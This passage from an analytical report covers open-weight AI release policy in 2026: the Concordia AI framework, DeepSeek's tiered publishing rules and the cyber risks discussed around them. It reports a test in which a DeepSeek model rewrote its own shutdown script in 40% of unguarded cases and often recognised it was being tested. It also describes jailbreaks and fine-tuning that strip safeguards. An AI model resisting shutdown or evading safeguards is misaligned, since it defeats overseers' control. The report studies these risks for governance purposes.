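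The calm in September also does not show what would have happened in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had been looking for flaws for almost five months. If they had fixed the worst ones, the calm would be partly a result of the restriction that Lambert thinks was unnecessary. The evidence is therefore consistent with both his view and Anthropic's.

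### Black October

Lambert returned to the question on 30 October. He largely stood by his earlier article, but the past month had made him nervous about it. People in the security industry were calling it "Black October" because of a run of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs, and stressed that he is not a security expert.

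These events are inconclusive too. A disclosure reports a flaw, often found by someone who wants it fixed, so a rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are using AI well. A disclosure can also help attackers, who learn where the flaw is and can exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. Such attacks seem to have become cheap. In one of Anthropic's experiments, according to Blanco, a working attack on a publicly known flaw cost $20.40. A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange is weak evidence about AI by itself, since such exchanges have suffered large thefts for years.

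Lambert also uses a browser flaw to explain why a model's ability in a test may not lead directly to harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. To profit from this, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, avoid detection and use the stolen files, and each step lowers the number of successful attacks. But criminals were already doing all of these things before 2026, and those who lacked only a working attack gain the most from a model that supplies one.

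To learn whether open models are causing harm, investigators would need to record which AI tools they find on attackers' computers and servers, and compare attacks before and after each release. They would also have to ask whether the attacker could have done the same with an older model. An attack that used GLM-5.3 but would have succeeded with GLM-5.2 counts as misuse of GLM-5.3, but not as part of the marginal risk of releasing it.

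## November and December 2026: separate approval for hosted service and for published weights

Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks concerned only that model. In November 2026, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a general framework for such decisions, and on 3 December DeepSeek published rules for its own models. Under both, a developer that has approved a model for its hosted service must decide separately whether to publish the weights, and needs more evidence to do so.

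### Four dimensions of danger

Tse and colleagues based their framework on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a general guide by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Much of that guide assumes that the developer controls access to the model and can check customers' identities, filter their requests or withdraw a release. Tse and colleagues went through it stage by stage and adapted the parts that depend on this control.

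They kept the guide's red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and its yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger precautions. To judge how close an open-weight model is to one of these lines, a developer considers four dimensions together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the local law and whatever oversight exists. People can build downloaded weights into a hospital's systems or a hobby project, and the developer usually sees neither.
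- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Besides malicious users, this covers honest mistakes and faults in the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do towards a particular harm when nobody adds safeguards. The developer should pay most attention to bottlenecks, the abilities that largely decide whether the harm can happen, and should measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
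- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because suppliers screen DNA orders.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users depend on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain all of it or build it into an agent. Well-resourced groups have data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Once the weights are published, all four groups can download them.

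The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threat source and the capability. The model crosses the threshold when that risk is more than society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one. This standard is reasonable for a service that opens country by country, but published weights reach every country on the same day, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

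### A lower threshold for open weights

As mentioned earlier, Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models, but they leave the size of the difference to the developer's overall judgement. An invented formula shows where it comes from. Let c be the capability that a tester measures in the model as released, u the capability that retraining could add, n the relative number of people who try to misuse it, and s the share of their attempts that safeguards outside the model stop. If society can absorb an amount of harm R, the release is acceptable as long as

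n × (1 − s) × (c + u) ≤ R.

The highest acceptable value of c is therefore R / (n × (1 − s)) − u. The table starts with a hosted model and R at 40, then adds the effects of publication one at a time.

| Situation | n | s | u | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 1 | 50% | 0 | 80 |
| Filters gone | 1 | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| More people able to misuse it | 1.25 | 0% | 0 | 32 |
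| Retraining adds skill | 1.25 | 0% | 10 | 22 |

Most of the drop here comes from losing the filters, though other numbers would give a different result. If better defences raised R to 60, the last figure would rise to 38. Tse and colleagues hope for something like this, since they think community efforts to find and fix problems may eventually let developers raise the threshold for open models.

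A developer that has already retrained its model to be dangerous has measured c + u directly. It should compare that score with 32, because comparing it with 22 would count the effect of retraining twice. Comparing an unmodified model's score with 32 would be a more dangerous mistake. A threshold for open weights is therefore useful only if the developer says which version of the model it applies to.

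### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones by residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer's precautions.

| Zone | Residual risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for signs of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or hosts the model while evaluating the weights |
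| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

The green zone is hard to enter because the risk has to be acceptable for modified weights too. A developer therefore needs an estimate of W(M, b), the worst that someone with budget b could make of model M, and testing the bare weights can't provide one.

Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone, because most of the usual precautions there depend on controlling access. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend intermediate steps, citing Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 to security partners before the public as an example. Such steps are a good way to gather evidence, but they do not make the weights any less dangerous. Before publishing a yellow model's weights, a developer should have to show either that these steps produced evidence for moving the model into the green zone or that society's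 defences improved in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the training method, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. Under this rule, a developer that moves from a hosted service to published weights has to test again even if it hasn't changed the model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can only ask others, such as the platforms that host copies, to limit the damage.

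### DeepSeek's two approvals

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on 3 December. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the technology site 智东西, gives the most detailed account. DeepSeek had taken the document down by the following day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a news article that describes the policy from copies others had saved. The news article gives no reason for the removal, so DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have moved the file.

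DeepSeek says it still intends to publish weights, and it doesn't treat openness itself as a risk. But ChinaTechNews reports that the company now approves each channel separately, so a model cleared for its website and programming interface does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek's evaluators assess capability, propensity and safeguards for each channel, and the safeguard results can easily differ.

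DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying a few very influential decision-makers. Loss of control means an AI system departs from its intended goals and escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself.

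In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. The tiers depend on the new model's result in that area (S), the best open-weight model's result (O) and the closed models' result (F).

| Tier | Result | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | S < O | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
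| L2 | O ≤ S < F | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, puts its safeguards in place, completes tests without guardrails, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | S ≥ F | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, records the margin internally and gets the committee's approval |

For L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. 程 lists testing without guardrails among the L2 conditions, but 观察者网 reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must undergo it. That makes sense, because DeepSeek needs to know how the weights perform without filters before it can assign them a tier.

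In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how far the remaining risk is from an unacceptable outcome. It uses five red lines from Framework 2.0 and, according to 观察者网, defines the risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Tse and colleagues use these three dimensions and a fourth, societal resilience. DeepSeek also records the severity and likelihood of each harm, how uncertain the estimates are and why, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative increase is a sensible response to the objection that many small increases can add up to a large one, but it doesn't limit the total.

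凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability if the risk is too high.

### Who decides

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases.

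This independence is valuable because an evaluator whose manager wants to meet a launch date has a reason not to look very hard for problems. But it protects the test results more than the decision to release. The committee that weighs the results includes people who built the model and people who sell products based on it, and the outside experts attend by invitation. The committee could approve the release even after an evaluator honestly reported a worrying result.

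### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that trails the best open model in three areas and matches closed models in hacking. The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Area | New model | Best open model | Closed models | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 70 | L1 |
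| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, so the new model is L3 for cyberattacks. A single overall ranking would put it in L1, because it averages about 56, below the best open model's 60 and the closed models' 71. The weights can't be split by area, so DeepSeek has to meet the L3 conditions to publish any of them.

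DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service if filters and monitoring kept the risk acceptable. For the weights, suppose the red line for hacking is a score of 90 and the model scores 80 without guardrails. The committee might accept that 10-point margin. But if a well-funded group could raise the score to 93 by training the model on hacking tasks, the true worst case would be above the red line, and DeepSeek would discover this only if it tried such training itself.

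DeepSeek might prefer to remove some of the hacking ability before publication. A 9.5-point reduction, which Moonshot achieved with Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hacking test, would lower the score to 70.5, just inside L2 because the best open model scores 70. DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but L2 does not explicitly require a recorded safety margin. An attacker who restored the removed ability by fine-tuning would then have the L3 model.

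### What testing without guardrails covers

DeepSeek switches off only the filters on its servers for the test. The model can still refuse requests, which could hide some of its ability and put it in too low a tier.

The reported conditions don't require DeepSeek to remove refusals or fine-tune the model before testing it. They cover the bare weights and let DeepSeek's evaluators decide whether to test modified ones. This is the largest difference between DeepSeek's policy and the framework by Tse and colleagues, who want developers to treat worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before publishing weights.

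Most of the safeguards that 程 describes also do little to stop someone who modifies the weights. DeepSeek filters its training data and trains its models to behave safely. The effects of both remain in the published weights, but attackers can undo the safety training cheaply. DeepSeek also relies on model cards, licence terms and acceptable-use rules, but people who want to commit crimes will ignore such rules. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which in its standard form places no limits on what people use the software for.

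### The shutdown test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much of a model's safe behaviour can depend on filters. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and Concordia AI published its results on 25 November. The assessment therefore could not have influenced the decision to publish these weights.

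The shutdown figures given earlier come from this assessment. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, a 70% reduction.

Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks, adapting them as it went. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The attacks changed only the prompts, so the results show that a downloaded model loses much of its protection even before anyone retrains it.

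Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because its records of this test frequently showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A model that thinks it is in a test may resist shutdown more or less often than it would in real use. The comparison between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, as long as the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

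The testers also worked entirely through a programming interface. If the interface ran the same weights as the downloaded file, their results without guardrails are a good substitute for testing that file. But Concordia AI did not alter the model, so the results don't indicate how it would behave after retraining.

### A standard that moves with the competition

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all the areas it tested. If DeepSeek assigns tiers by capability, as Yicai Global describes, the model would be L1 in every area, even loss of control, where it had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. The 40% result concerns what the model is inclined to do, so it wouldn't raise the tier, but DeepSeek's evaluators would have to consider it in the ordinary safety assessment.

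The comparison also depends on its date. One of the open models Concordia AI used was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published about two weeks after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The competing open models were weaker when V4 Pro was released, so the November comparison doesn't show which tier it would have been in then.

Suppose that DeepSeek keeps the invented model private, and a year later another company publishes an open model that scores 82 in hacking, while closed models have reached 90. DeepSeek's model still scores 80 but is now L1 in every area. DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even if the red line had been at 75 all along and the model was over it. DeepSeek does say that it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so it might still find the problem in its ordinary assessment.

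The best defence of L1 is the usual marginal-risk argument, which holds only if the new model is still weaker than the best open model after both are modified. A lower score as published doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the new model scores 50 in biology as published and 75 after retraining, while the best open model goes from 60 to 65. The new model is 10 points behind as published, but an attacker could retrain it to be 10 points ahead of the retrained open model. To know whether the new model belongs in L1, DeepSeek would have to compare retrained versions of both.

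The tiers also overlap if an open model outscores the closed ones. If closed models score 80 and the best open model scores 82, a new model with 81 meets the definitions of both L1 and L3. This could happen, since GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on one hacking test. The cautious solution would be to apply the higher tier.

A model's level also depends on which closed models DeepSeek counts. If DeepSeek counted a restricted one, such as Claude Mythos Preview, a new model could be more dangerous than anything available to the public and still be rated only L2.

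### Judgement and unpublished margins

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Judgement has an advantage because tests become too easy as models improve, so a limit of 70% on an old test could soon mean very little. Tse and colleagues also recommend an overall judgement. But a judgement is easier than a fixed limit to adjust in favour of a release that people already want.

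The requirement for a safety margin at L3 has the same weakness. DeepSeek has to record the margin, so the committee can at least examine the record and later investigators can use it as evidence. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss.

A developer can legitimately keep parts of such an analysis private, because attackers could learn from it where the model is most useful to them. DeepSeek could still let outsiders check its reasoning by disclosing only which tests it used, whether it removed the model's refusals, how much training it gave its simulated attacker and how large a margin it required. It could also show the rest to an outside reviewer in confidence.

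程 reports that DeepSeek has promised that each model card will confirm that the model was assessed under the policy, name the areas of risk, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. How informative the cards are will depend on how much detail DeepSeek provides. A card that gives scores in all four areas for the model tested without guardrails would let readers compare DeepSeek's claims with their own tests of the downloaded weights.

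### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights increases this risk compared with a closed release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But they adopt the red lines from Framework 2.0, which include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be in the red zone.

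DeepSeek's policy covers hosted services as well as published weights, so it would need to include loss of control whether or not publishing weights affects that risk. Publishing them may well increase it, because nobody can switch off or roll back every copy of a downloaded model that misbehaves.

Concordia AI's own shutdown test is some evidence for this view. In the assessment, which shared several contributors with the framework, including Brian Tse, the model resisted shutdown more than three times as much without guardrails as with them. This makes it harder to justify leaving out loss of control, though it is far from showing that open weights make it likely, since the model often recognised the test and had little ability to act on its own for long.

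### How common such rules are

DeepSeek's policy on advanced AI risks is reportedly the first in China to deal specifically with publishing weights. Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds for open-weight models, and that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools. The survey by Casper and colleagues showed that published tests of modified weights are even rarer.

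Other Chinese companies have recently taken narrower steps. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights, and Moonshot had already done so in October. Reducing one ability doesn't require a general procedure for deciding what to publish. DeepSeek has described such a procedure but hasn't yet shown how it would apply it to an L3 model.

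Companies can change voluntary rules when they become inconvenient. The European Union has gone further, and Tse and colleagues describe how its AI Act and the accompanying code of practice apply to open models that pose systemic risks. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk can also become a provider, with duties of their own. Those duties affect companies that openly adapt a model for sale, but will do little to stop an anonymous attacker who removes its refusals and uploads the result.
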